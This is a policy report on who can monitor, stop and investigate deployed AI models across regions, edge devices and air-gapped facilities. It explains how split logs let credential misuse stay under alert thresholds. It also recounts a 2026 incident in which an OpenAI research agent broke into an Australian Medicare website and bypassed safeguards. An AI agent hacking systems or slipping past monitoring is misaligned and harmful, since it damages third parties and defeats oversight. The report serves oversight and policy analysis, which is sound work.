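A stolen credential makes the harm from splitting a log by region easier to measure. Suppose a hospital group uses one credential, a secret code that identifies its software to the provider, across India, Europe and the United States. A thief copies it and uses it four times in each region in one day, for a total of 12 uses. The provider's rule flags any credential that unfamiliar computers use at least ten times in a day.

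| Log | Uses recorded | Does it reach ten? |
|---|---|---|
| India | 4 | No |
| Europe | 4 | No |
| United States | 4 | No |
| All three combined | 12 | Yes |

With n separate logs and a threshold of T uses a day, the thief can use the credential up to n × (T − 1) times a day without triggering the rule. If there are three logs and the threshold is ten, the thief can use it 27 times a day, compared with nine if the logs were combined.

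The provider could lower the threshold in each region to four. If ten uses are spread over three logs, at least one log must contain four or more, so this would catch everything the combined rule catches. It would also produce many more false alarms. Suppose 10,000 credentials with honest users each have an average of three uses a day from unfamiliar computers, because people travel and buy new laptops. If these uses happen at random and each credential stays in one region, a threshold of ten would flag about 11 credentials on a typical day. A threshold of four would flag about 3,500.

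Sharing counts works much better. Each region uses the same secret key to convert the credential into a code, so the code is the same in every region, but nobody without the key can recover the credential from it. The region then sends only the code, the date and the number of uses to a central tally, so no prompt or response crosses a border. The combined count is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, which triggers suspension of the credential in all three regions.

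A provider could do this under many existing contracts. OpenAI's commitment on data location doesn't cover metadata, so the company could count uses of a credential worldwide even if the customer had zero data retention (ZDR). But the strictest location rules, such as Europe's proposed criteria for sensitive public services and India's rules for designated organizations, might bar a provider from sending even a count abroad. Under the GDPR, the code could be personal data, but the provider could still send it abroad if it met the usual conditions for such transfers.

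Counts are less useful for detecting a thief who behaves like a normal user. Anthropic says that stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. If a thief uses an accounting firm's credential at ordinary times and in ordinary amounts, requests for malware may be the only sign of the theft. Regions could share a category with each count, such as "malware: 4", and the combined tally would then show 12 malware requests from the accounting firm.

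Even with categories, the central office would miss the connection in Houze's example if the two conversations took place in different regions and both looked innocent. More detailed labels, such as the name of the software under discussion, might reveal it, but they would also expose more of the customer's work to the central office. If a label is as specific as "asked about a rare genetic disease in a patient aged six", removing the prompt protects very little.

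If the hospital group can lawfully keep all its text together in its own storage, monitoring software could also examine the 12 uses together there. This would not help with an attacker who uses credentials from 12 unrelated companies, because each company's storage would contain only one use. To connect those uses, the provider would have to compare alerts across customers.

### When a cloud company does the monitoring

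Either Amazon or Anthropic may monitor a business that uses Claude through Amazon, depending on which product the business bought. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data under the same controls as on its own service. With Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, the retained data stays with Amazon. Similarly, data retained on Google's cloud stays with Google.

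Enterprise Frontier Safeguards follows the same division. According to Pogorelec, for Bedrock and the version that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its systems. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's staff can read the conversations. Support for Microsoft's cloud was planned but not yet available in late November.

When the cloud company does the monitoring, the company that sees the traffic may not be the one that understands the model. Anthropic knows how Claude fails and which new attacks are spreading, but Amazon has the requests that would contain those attacks. Amazon therefore needs up-to-date detection methods from Anthropic, and it needs to tell Anthropic about attacks on Claude. But because Amazon sells models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, it might notice a customer who splits an attack between them, which neither developer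 could see alone.

A cloud company that only rents out machines knows much less. In the 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that such companies act as intermediaries for regulators by securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. They argued that these companies can tell whether a workload is training or inference, and how much computing it uses, from information they mostly already have and without reading the customer's data.

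For a deployed model, this information could reveal an undeclared service running on 5,000 accelerators or help an investigator check whether a suspended service had stopped. It does little to help detect misuse, because writing a thousand phishing emails takes about as much computing as writing a thousand hotel confirmations. To tell them apart, the cloud company has to run the model service itself or receive alerts from the company that does.

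### Where the reviewers sit

A provider can store every log in the required country without having any reviewers there. Microsoft, for example, promises local reviewers in Europe but not in India. Local reviewers cost more because misuse can happen at any hour, and covering all 168 hours in a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. One team could cover three regions if there were few alerts, but three separate teams would need at least 15 people. Without a local reviewer overnight, an alert at midnight in Mumbai would have to wait until morning, even if a reviewer in California was free.

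Anthropic's retention policy restricts review to approved people but does not promise that they work in a particular country. OpenAI's outside contractors keep samples of flagged content only until the review ends. OpenAI starts moderating a business's private custom chatbots only after the customer acts, for example when an employee reports one. Restricting foreign reviewers would make little difference for these chatbots if no employee ever reported one.

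When the customer does the review, its staff are usually in the right country already and understand the work, but they may be reluctant to report their own employer or a profitable client. An outside reviewer has less reason to overlook problems but can misunderstand an unfamiliar business.

### Does privacy explain the loss better than location?

Privacy would reduce monitoring even if every machine and customer were in Virginia. OpenAI keeps no more text from an American bank that uses its US region with ZDR than it does from the hospital in Mumbai. Anthropic's dispute with its customers also had little to do with borders. Its original 30-day rule applied in every region. Anthropic designed its new system with more than 100 customers and consulted every systemically important US bank. Their concerns included confidentiality, the work of approving another company to hold their data, and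 who could read it.

Customers can choose data location and retention separately, at least technically. For example, a European customer of OpenAI can keep its data in Europe and still allow reviewers to read flagged content under Safety Retention.

In India, however, OpenAI does not offer them separately. Even if the hospital would accept a 30-day abuse log stored in India, OpenAI's Indian region requires it to remove its content from the log. The hospital asked only for local storage, but the result is the same as if it had objected to monitoring. One plausible reason is cost, since OpenAI would otherwise have to maintain separate logs, and perhaps separate review teams, in each region.

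The two causes can also be hard to separate in law. The Next Web notes that logs held by a provider are awkward to approve under the EU's data protection law and under stricter rules for health and financial records. A hospital in Lyon may ask for ZDR because it worries about privacy in general, or because the provider is American and the log might end up abroad. A local log would address only the second concern.

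Location restrictions can limit monitoring even when the customer accepts retention. They can split one attacker's activity between several logs, prevent reviewers in one country from helping another, and stop counts from crossing a border. Each of these limits monitoring less than having no text does. A provider with a 30-day log in Mumbai and permission to share counts could catch the thief with 12 uses, and so could a provider with every server in Virginia and no stored text. But the provider in Virginia would probably miss the person in Houze's example who asks two innocent-looking questions a week apart.

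## Who can monitor a model that runs on a device, at the network edge or in a disconnected facility?

The owner of a machine can usually monitor a model that runs on it, even without a network connection. The developer can monitor it only if the machine sends data back. Moving a model out of a large data center therefore shifts oversight from the developer to the owner. This works if the owner wants to catch misuse, but not if the owner is misusing the model.

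Edge inference runs a model on the user's device or on a small server nearby. A disconnected deployment puts the model in a facility with no network link to its developer.

### Why some models run outside large data centers

A car braking for a pedestrian needs a faster response than a distant server can give, and robots often do too. Google DeepMind gave response time as one reason for building Gemini Robotics On-Device, a 2025 model that runs on the robot.

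At remote sites, losing the connection is a bigger worry than latency. Microsoft gives the example of an offshore platform or mine where workers use a model to look up safety procedures. The workers could tolerate a half-second delay but not an outage, and a model on a local server keeps answering if the site loses its outside connection.

Fully disconnected sites usually exist because of secrecy or law. Google sells an "air-gapped" product, which is physically cut off from outside networks. According to Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the product has US Defense Department authorization at Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to Secret. Military analysts could wait 200 ms for an answer from an ordinary cloud, but they aren't allowed to send secret documents to it.

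Companies often give several reasons for running models locally. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, quotes the head of Samsung SDS, who says local Gemini models avoid cloud latency and protect the company's data. Samsung SDS uses them for quality control and to predict when factory machines will need maintenance. Inspecting parts on a moving line may require a quick answer, but a warning that a bearing will wear out next month doesn't need to arrive within 200 ms.

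How much oversight is possible depends partly on why the model runs locally. A robot that can't wait for remote approval of each movement can still upload a record at night for later review. An offshore platform that loses its connection can send its logs when the link returns. A thousand requests of 1,500 tokens each come to about 6 MB of text. Robot video is much larger, at about 18 GB for an eight-hour shift at 5 megabits per second, so a developer would probably collect only clips of unusual events. Secrecy limits oversight more than the need for speed or a lost connection does, because it forbids uploading the records.

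### Fitting a large model onto a small machine

Memory is the main obstacle to running a large model locally. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and the machine has to hold all of them:

memory in GB ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

*Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model needs 140 GB of memory, which is more than an 80 GB data center chip can hold. Quantization reduces this by storing each parameter with fewer bits. The table applies the formula to four models and excludes the extra working memory that each prompt needs.

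| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Where the 4-bit version could fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano, larger version | 3.25 billion | 6.5 GB | 1.6 GB | Phone |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | Gaming computer |
| Llama, 70B version | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Laptop with 64 GB of memory |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 710 GB | 178 GB | Desktop with 512 GB of memory |

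Quantization rounds the parameters, so it can change a model's answers. A safety test of the 16-bit version therefore doesn't fully describe the 4-bit version, and an owner who compresses a model may be the only person who can test the compressed version.

Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. The small model takes less computation to run but usually contains less knowledge. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters at a time, but the machine still has to store the rest.

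When a model is too large for a device, the device can still do some of the work. In the simplest arrangement, a phone answers easy requests itself and sends hard ones to a data center. The provider can monitor the hard requests, which probably include much of the serious misuse because it tends to require a more capable model. A more complicated arrangement runs the first layers of a model on the device and the rest on a server. The server receives lists of numbers instead of the user's words, so an ordinary text filter can't check the request, though it can still check any answer the server produces.

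### How far local models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single top gaming chip, costing under $2,500, matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that gap has stayed the same, a gaming computer in December 2026 can run a model about as capable as the best models from December 2025 to June 2026. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the gap in ordinary use may be longer.

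Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search*, asked eight open-weight models to find 70 scientific papers on the web from descriptions at three levels of detail. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, succeeded 39% of the time overall and 69% when the description contained distinctive technical clues. They didn't test frontier models, so the result doesn't measure the gap between those and open-weight models. It does suggest that a small laboratory can get useful work from a model that runs on its own hardware, where nobody outside can see it, as long as someone checks the results.

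Local models can also be slow. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut used a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, a desktop computer they price at €7,000 to €8,000. Given a prompt of about 131,000 tokens, their best model took 162 seconds to read it and write a short answer. Epoch AI's curve for GPT-6 Astra predicts a wait of less than four seconds for the first token on a 100,000-token prompt. If the hospital in Mumbai ran its model on a Mac to avoid the delay to Virginia, it would save a fraction of a second of network time but could add more than two minutes of computation.

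The Mac also handled only one request at a time, which limits large-scale misuse. Someone who wanted to run hundreds of agents at once would need many such machines or a rented data center, where someone else could monitor the activity.

But the capability gap only delays the risk. Suppose a new frontier model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Its developer could monitor for such requests while the model runs in the cloud, but after about a year a comparable model might run on a gaming computer that nobody monitors. Developers of open-weight models could lengthen the delay by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by not publishing their most capable models.

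The gap is also much smaller for organizations with large budgets. Microsoft says customers can scale its private systems from a single small server to a full data center. Microsoft (2026) also announced support for Nvidia's HGX B300, an eight-chip server with about 2 TB of memory, enough for a model with more than a trillion parameters. Google offers Gemini models on air-gapped hardware, although the newest ones it announced in April 2026 were from its smaller, faster Flash line. A government can therefore run a much better model out of its developer's sight than a person with a laptop can.

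### Phones and edge servers

A developer can design a phone app so that users' questions never reach the developer. For example, Microsoft offers software for building apps that run a model on the device. According to its *What is Foundry Local*, user data never leaves the device, the app works offline and the developer needs no servers. The developer can still change the model or its filters by releasing an update, but a user who stays offline will keep the old version.

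Edge servers are easier to oversee because they belong to a company that serves many people. They may be in a mobile network's base station or in an office building. The company can usually read requests there and can filter or log them.

Many small sites can split those logs even further than three regions do. If each of 200 edge servers has a threshold of ten uses a day, the thief could use the stolen credential nine times on each, or 1,800 times a day in total, without being detected. Within one country, the operator can usually combine the counts, so this is more a design problem than a legal one.

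### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's devices run small models themselves and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, a service on Apple's own servers. Apple designed the service so that the company would have no conversations to review. Apple's engineers explained in 2024 that the device encrypts each request so that only particular servers can read it, and that the server deletes the request after answering. Apple's staff cannot log in to the servers remotely, and only a fixed set of technical logs and measurements can leave them.

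Ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) depends largely on a provider keeping its promise, whereas Apple has tried to make retention technically impossible. Apple can still add a safety filter in the next software version or shut the service down. But if someone used the service to plan a fraud in March, neither Apple nor the police could recover the conversation from the servers in April. The only copy might be on the user's phone.

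The owner of a disconnected facility may keep every conversation for years, but the developer cannot add a filter or stop the model.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. If a hosting company runs the model, that company sees the traffic, chooses the filters and decides how long to keep logs. The original developer normally sees neither the traffic nor the logs. It can publish a safer version but can't replace the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

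A host can withdraw an open-weight model from its service or ban a customer, but the customer can switch to another host or run the same model itself that afternoon. Suspension is therefore a weaker threat than it is at a provider like OpenAI, where a banned user loses access to the company's newest models.

If the hospital in Mumbai ran an open-weight model on its own server, it could keep patient notes in India without relying on promises from an American company. It would also be responsible for all the monitoring. The system logs that India requires might record only that a doctor used the model at 3:14 p.m., with nothing about the request.

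### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to keep data and control within one country or region, often with local staff. *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026) explains that the telecom company Proximus combines its own cloud service with Microsoft's technology in Luxembourg. If Proximus's staff run the machines, they can restrict access, keep logs and stop a model, while Microsoft still writes the software updates.

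Luxembourg's authorities would then have a local company to call during an incident. The developer might know less about the incident, because the local operator would have the evidence and might not share it.

Local staff may work for a foreign-owned company. Techzine's *Microsoft Azure Local, 365 Local generally available* describes Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud as an attempt to be as European as possible while the company remains American. The parent company would still be subject to US court orders.

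### Disconnected facilities

Microsoft and Google sell systems that keep working without a connection to the vendor. Microsoft's Foundry Local, which runs AI models on customers' own servers, became generally available on its Azure Local platform in November 2026. In disconnected mode, the management software also runs on site, so local administrators control the models, user accounts and security settings.

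Microsoft learns very little from a fully air-gapped customer. *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* requires the customer to get approval and pay by the number of processor cores it plans to use. Microsoft therefore knows who the customer is and roughly how large the system is, but receives no metadata from the installation. It may not even know which model is running, since, according to *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?*, customers can use models from their own collections.

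The customer also chooses the safeguards. A new Microsoft feature, still in preview, lets customers apply filters based on whichever safety model they prefer. A hospital could reduce false alarms by picking one that understands medical questions, but an owner with bad intentions could presumably pick a very weak one.

Someone has to carry updates into a disconnected facility. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, customers should download the software elsewhere, bring it in on a portable drive and check that nobody has altered the files. If a facility brings in updates every 30 days, a new safety fix will wait 15 days on average. Microsoft's customers also carry files out when they need help, because its engineers can't otherwise see the logs.

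Microsoft is also testing a way for customers to switch from a connected system to a disconnected one without interrupting the system's work. A company could start with remote support and later cut the link, after which Microsoft would depend on whatever information the company chose to send.

### Cloud and edge in classified military use

OpenAI has said it prefers cloud deployment because it makes safeguards easier to maintain. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes OpenAI's contract for classified use of its models by the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War. OpenAI agreed to provide the models only through the cloud, where it can run and update its own classifiers. Staff with security clearances also help oversee their use. OpenAI argues that keeping its models off edge devices makes its limits on surveillance and autonomous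 weapons easier to enforce.

It also says that a cloud-only model could not power fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model at the edge. This is too strong, since a drone could fly with a small controller on board and get its targets from a large model in a data center. A better argument is that an enemy can jam the drone's connection, so a military that wanted reliable autonomous weapons would want the model on board. OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, staff and contract to prevent a drone from getting its targets from a remote model.

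Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it has no access to Claude and no "kill switch" once the Defense Department deploys the model for classified use, according to Miller and Swift's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also said it had no visibility into the deployed system.

Both companies had a stake in their claims. OpenAI was defending a controversial contract, so it emphasized its control. Anthropic was challenging the government's decision to label it a "supply chain risk", and Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) describes its filing as a response to claims that the company could manipulate Claude on military networks. Anthropic later won a ruling, but according to Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR*, the ruling did not settle whether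 a company can tell the military how to fight.

The two accounts can both be true. Anthropic had worked with Amazon's cloud business and the software company Palantir to supply Claude to defense and intelligence agencies, so even when a model runs in a cloud, its developer needs more to see what the model is doing. It needs its own software and cleared staff inside the classified network, and a contract that keeps them there.

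Google appears to have accepted weaker terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The government would therefore have a say in which requests Google's filters blocked, even if Google could see every request.

### Who can do what

The table shows the usual division of control. Confidential computing can stop an operator from reading requests, and a contract can give the developer more or less access.

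| Arrangement | Who sees inputs and outputs? | Who can update safeguards? | Who can withdraw the model? | What records survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-managed model on a phone or robot | The user or owner; the developer if the device reports back | The developer, when the device connects | The developer, when the device connects | Data on the device and anything it uploaded |
| Regional edge server | The edge operator | The edge operator, or the developer if it manages the model | The edge operator | Logs at each site, plus any central copy |
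| Open-weight model at a third-party host | The host | The host | The host, but only from its own service | The host's logs |
| Sovereign cloud run by local staff | The local operator | The local operator, often with the supplier's updates | The local operator | The local operator's logs |
| Disconnected deployment | The facility's owner | The owner, with updates carried in by hand | The owner | The owner's logs; the supplier has sales and license records |

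### Does local mean unmonitored?

A local model can be better monitored than one in the cloud. Sambi describes a Google system for local deployments that can log every request to a model. Google's air-gapped product also includes tools that help the customer detect harmful content, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A ministry that uses both could have a complete record of its employees' requests, whereas OpenAI keeps almost no text from a cloud customer with zero data retention.

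The ministry's logs are useful for catching a dishonest employee, but much less useful if the minister ordered the misuse, because the people who keep them work for the minister. Also, nobody outside the ministry can compare them with other customers' logs.

Connected machines can send data to an outside party. On Azure Local, for example, Microsoft can collect technical data and diagnostic logs, and the customer can give Microsoft's engineers read-only remote access. Microsoft could learn from such data that a model keeps crashing, but probably not what someone asked it.

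A car company can collect data from its whole fleet and send updates, which a car installs only if a digital signature proves they came from the company. In December 2023, Tesla used a wireless update to add warnings to the driver-assistance system in about two million US cars. A developer could fix a faulty model on household robots the same way, without running the model in its own data center.

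Fleet data helps the company monitor its vehicles but doesn't necessarily help anyone else do so. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have detailed data from the car. A specialist hired by the lawyers recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla. Investigators depend less on the manufacturer when they can read a car's recorder directly. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires such a recorder, which must store each time the system switches on, switches off or asks the driver to take over.

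Other companies may also see what a local model does. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut point out that their models still send search queries to outside services, even though the prompts stay in the laboratory. If someone used a local agent to break into a bank, the bank could find traces of the agent's actions in its own logs, but it would not see the instructions behind them.

An air-gapped model leaves no such traces outside, but it also can't send an email or attack a bank over a network. It can cause harm outside the facility only if a person takes its output out of the building or acts on its advice. Guards who search for portable drives would still miss a recipe that someone has memorized.

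## Who can respond when a deployed model causes harm in another country?

The company that runs a model can usually stop it within minutes. The country where the harm occurs can protect its own computers, but it often has to wait for that company to explain what happened. Delays of weeks occur when nobody notices the harm, when the records no longer exist, or when the people who know about the harm have no duty to tell anyone. Distance adds almost no delay, since an order to stop a model can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second.

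### From detection to recovery

Suppose the hospital in Mumbai orders supplies through an AI agent that relies on an OpenAI model, which Amazon runs in India. The agent breaks into a supplier's database in Singapore and deletes half the entries. OpenAI is the developer, Amazon the operator, the hospital the customer and India the host state. The harm occurs in Singapore, which has none of the machines that run the model.

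The supplier will probably notice the problem first, because its stock figures are wrong. Amazon could notice sooner if its classifier flagged the agent's requests, and the hospital could too if somebody checked what the agent did overnight. OpenAI has little chance of noticing, because Amazon doesn't share the traffic with it.

Attribution is harder because the internet address in the supplier's log belongs to the agent's software, which may run on the hospital's own server. Investigators in Singapore could trace the attack to the hospital without learning that an AI model was involved. Only the hospital's records or Amazon's could show whether the model broke in after misinterpreting a routine order or because an employee told it to. If the hospital kept no record and Amazon's classifier flagged nothing, nobody may ever learn which happened.

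Containment is easier because several parties can do it independently. The supplier can block the address, the hospital can switch off the agent, and Amazon can cancel the hospital's access. OpenAI would have to ask Amazon to cancel it. India can give orders to the hospital and to Amazon regarding its Indian data centers. Singapore can't enforce orders in India, but it has some influence over Amazon because the company also has data centers and staff in Singapore.

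Preserving evidence is urgent because logs expire. Amazon keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days, counted from the attack rather than the first complaint. If the supplier needs six weeks to trace the address to Mumbai, Amazon will have deleted the traffic. The hospital can also destroy evidence by accident, for example by reinstalling the agent's software before copying its records.

The hospital must then notify the authorities. India's CERT-In requires organizations to report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, and its list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems. That may not cover an attack by an AI system. Even if it does, the report goes to an Indian agency, and the supplier in Singapore receives it only if someone passes it on.

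The supplier can restore its database from a backup without anyone's help. But before the hospital switches the agent back on, it needs to know whether the agent will do the same thing again. OpenAI is best placed to answer that, but it needs the text of the agent's requests, which may contain patient data that the hospital has promised to keep in India.

### Ways to stop a model

Canceling a customer's credentials is the narrowest option. It stops one account and leaves everyone else's service running, but an attacker with several accounts can switch to another.

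An operator can also withdraw a model from a region. This makes sense if the model is faulty, but it cuts off every customer using the model there. Customers without a location requirement can send their requests to another region. The hospital in Mumbai can't do that without breaking its own rule requiring local inference, so a regional shutdown affects customers like it the most.

A government can sometimes force a company to withdraw a model that runs on machines abroad. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. As in India's dispute with Mastercard, the regulator had power because it controlled access to a market. Such an order would not have worked on a disconnected model.

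Halting individual jobs is the fastest method, at least inside a developer's own research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers research inference workloads, such as those for training and evaluating models, so the 35-second figure does not cover a model that serves a hospital through Amazon. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats external deployment as a separate stage with its own protections.

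At 20 ms per token, a model can write 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for dozens of commands. But deciding to intervene can take much longer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for half an hour after the alert.

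Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This rule is sensible for experiments, where an unnecessary halt wastes some computing time. A hospital might not accept it, because a fault in the safety system would take away a tool doctors were using.

### The Medicare breach

The best-documented case of an AI agent causing harm in another country involves a research model rather than a commercial one. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during internal training and evaluation.

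Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

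| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
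| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| By September 24 | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach, in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, then waited another 29 days to tell Australia. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the company sent its message to a general email address. Services Australia meant that inbox for security tips from the public and checked it once a day, so the message sat there for almost 36 hours.

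The evidence was split between OpenAI, which had the agent's instructions and actions, and Services Australia, which had the server, including the test file. Australia had full legal authority over that server and could have examined it at any time, but nobody had a reason to look. According to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the agency might never have found the breach without OpenAI's email. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* lists court orders and police referrals among the ways to get more information about an AI agent's unauthorized access, but victims can't use these if they don't know that anything has happened.

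Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated", which makes the four-week wait harder to justify. Services Australia needed little more than the site's address and a description of the flaw to start fixing it. During the wait, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Kwon accepted that OpenAI should have given an early warning with partial information.

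Keeping records made the late discovery possible. If a customer's agent had broken into the site on June 19, OpenAI's default 30-day abuse log would have expired on July 19, more than three weeks before OpenAI documented the breach. Under zero data retention, OpenAI would have had no text to search.

Searching old records is also expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using around 7,000 GPUs to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. It had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. A government that seized all those records would need comparable computing power to find one breach in them.

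### Australia's response

In September, the government disclosed that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). It soon ordered departments to check the security of outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). It also asked the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) for a rapid review.

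PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticizes the government, which had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but not for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, which delayed discussion of its wider consequences. These problems help explain why the news took nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office.

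On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Williams, 2026) reports that the regulator would be able to penalize companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly". The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by their models, which would not require proof that anyone at the company intended the harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, and did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

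None of this is in force yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations only call for officials to consider a reporting duty and set no start date. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), the new laws are expected to begin in 2027 and may include stricter oversight of data centers.

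PM&C also wants Australia to encourage leading AI companies to do research, training and safety work there, to "maximise leverage" over them. Even if OpenAI's machines had been in Sydney, Australian officials would still have needed the company to search its records to discover the breach. Local investment gives a government leverage over a company, but officials can use it only once they know about a problem.

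### Who has to report what

Existing laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but most cover only severe harm. The table includes the main AI laws in Europe and the United States, and Australia's rules on cyber incidents.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authority where the incident occurred |
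| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Mainly catastrophic harm, or injury or death from a loss of control or stolen model weights | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
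| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Australia, critical infrastructure | A cyber incident that affects the asset | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Australia, ransomware | Paying a ransom | 72 hours | Australian Signals Directorate |

The EU's high-risk rules cover systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty on the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. OpenAI has signed the voluntary code, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

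Another trigger in California's law is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The Medicare breach probably triggered none of these duties. It injured nobody, did little damage and disrupted no essential service. OpenAI was also testing the agent internally, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the California and EU laws, applies its risk processes to internal models only in some cases, such as when a model might get around oversight. CNA reports that the agent bypassed safeguards during training, so OpenAI might have had to assess that behavior. Even so, the behavior would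 have been far below California's threshold for a catastrophe.

Australia's own laws place the duty to report on the victim. Its critical infrastructure law imposes reporting duties on the owners and operators of assets such as power grids and lets the government issue directions to them, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). *Personal submission 1*, sent to the Department of Home Affairs, describes last-resort powers that let the government step in when a company can't or won't respond. Even if the Medicare site had qualified as critical infrastructure, the duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach. The ransomware reporting duty in the *Cyber Security Act 2024* (2024) didn't apply because nobody paid a ransom.

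If all the deadlines had applied to OpenAI, starting on August 12, New York's 72 hours would have run out on August 15, the EU code's five days on August 17 and California's 15 days on August 27. OpenAI sent its email on September 10, so it would have missed them all. Even if it had met New York's deadline, the warning would have come 57 days after the breach instead of 83.

Most of the delay happened before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part. Such a deadline might even lengthen it, because a company that never searches its records never triggers the deadline. To shorten the whole delay, a law would also have to require companies to monitor agents as they run or review their logs within a fixed time. Australia's plan for independent checks could help if the checkers examine monitoring as well as the models.

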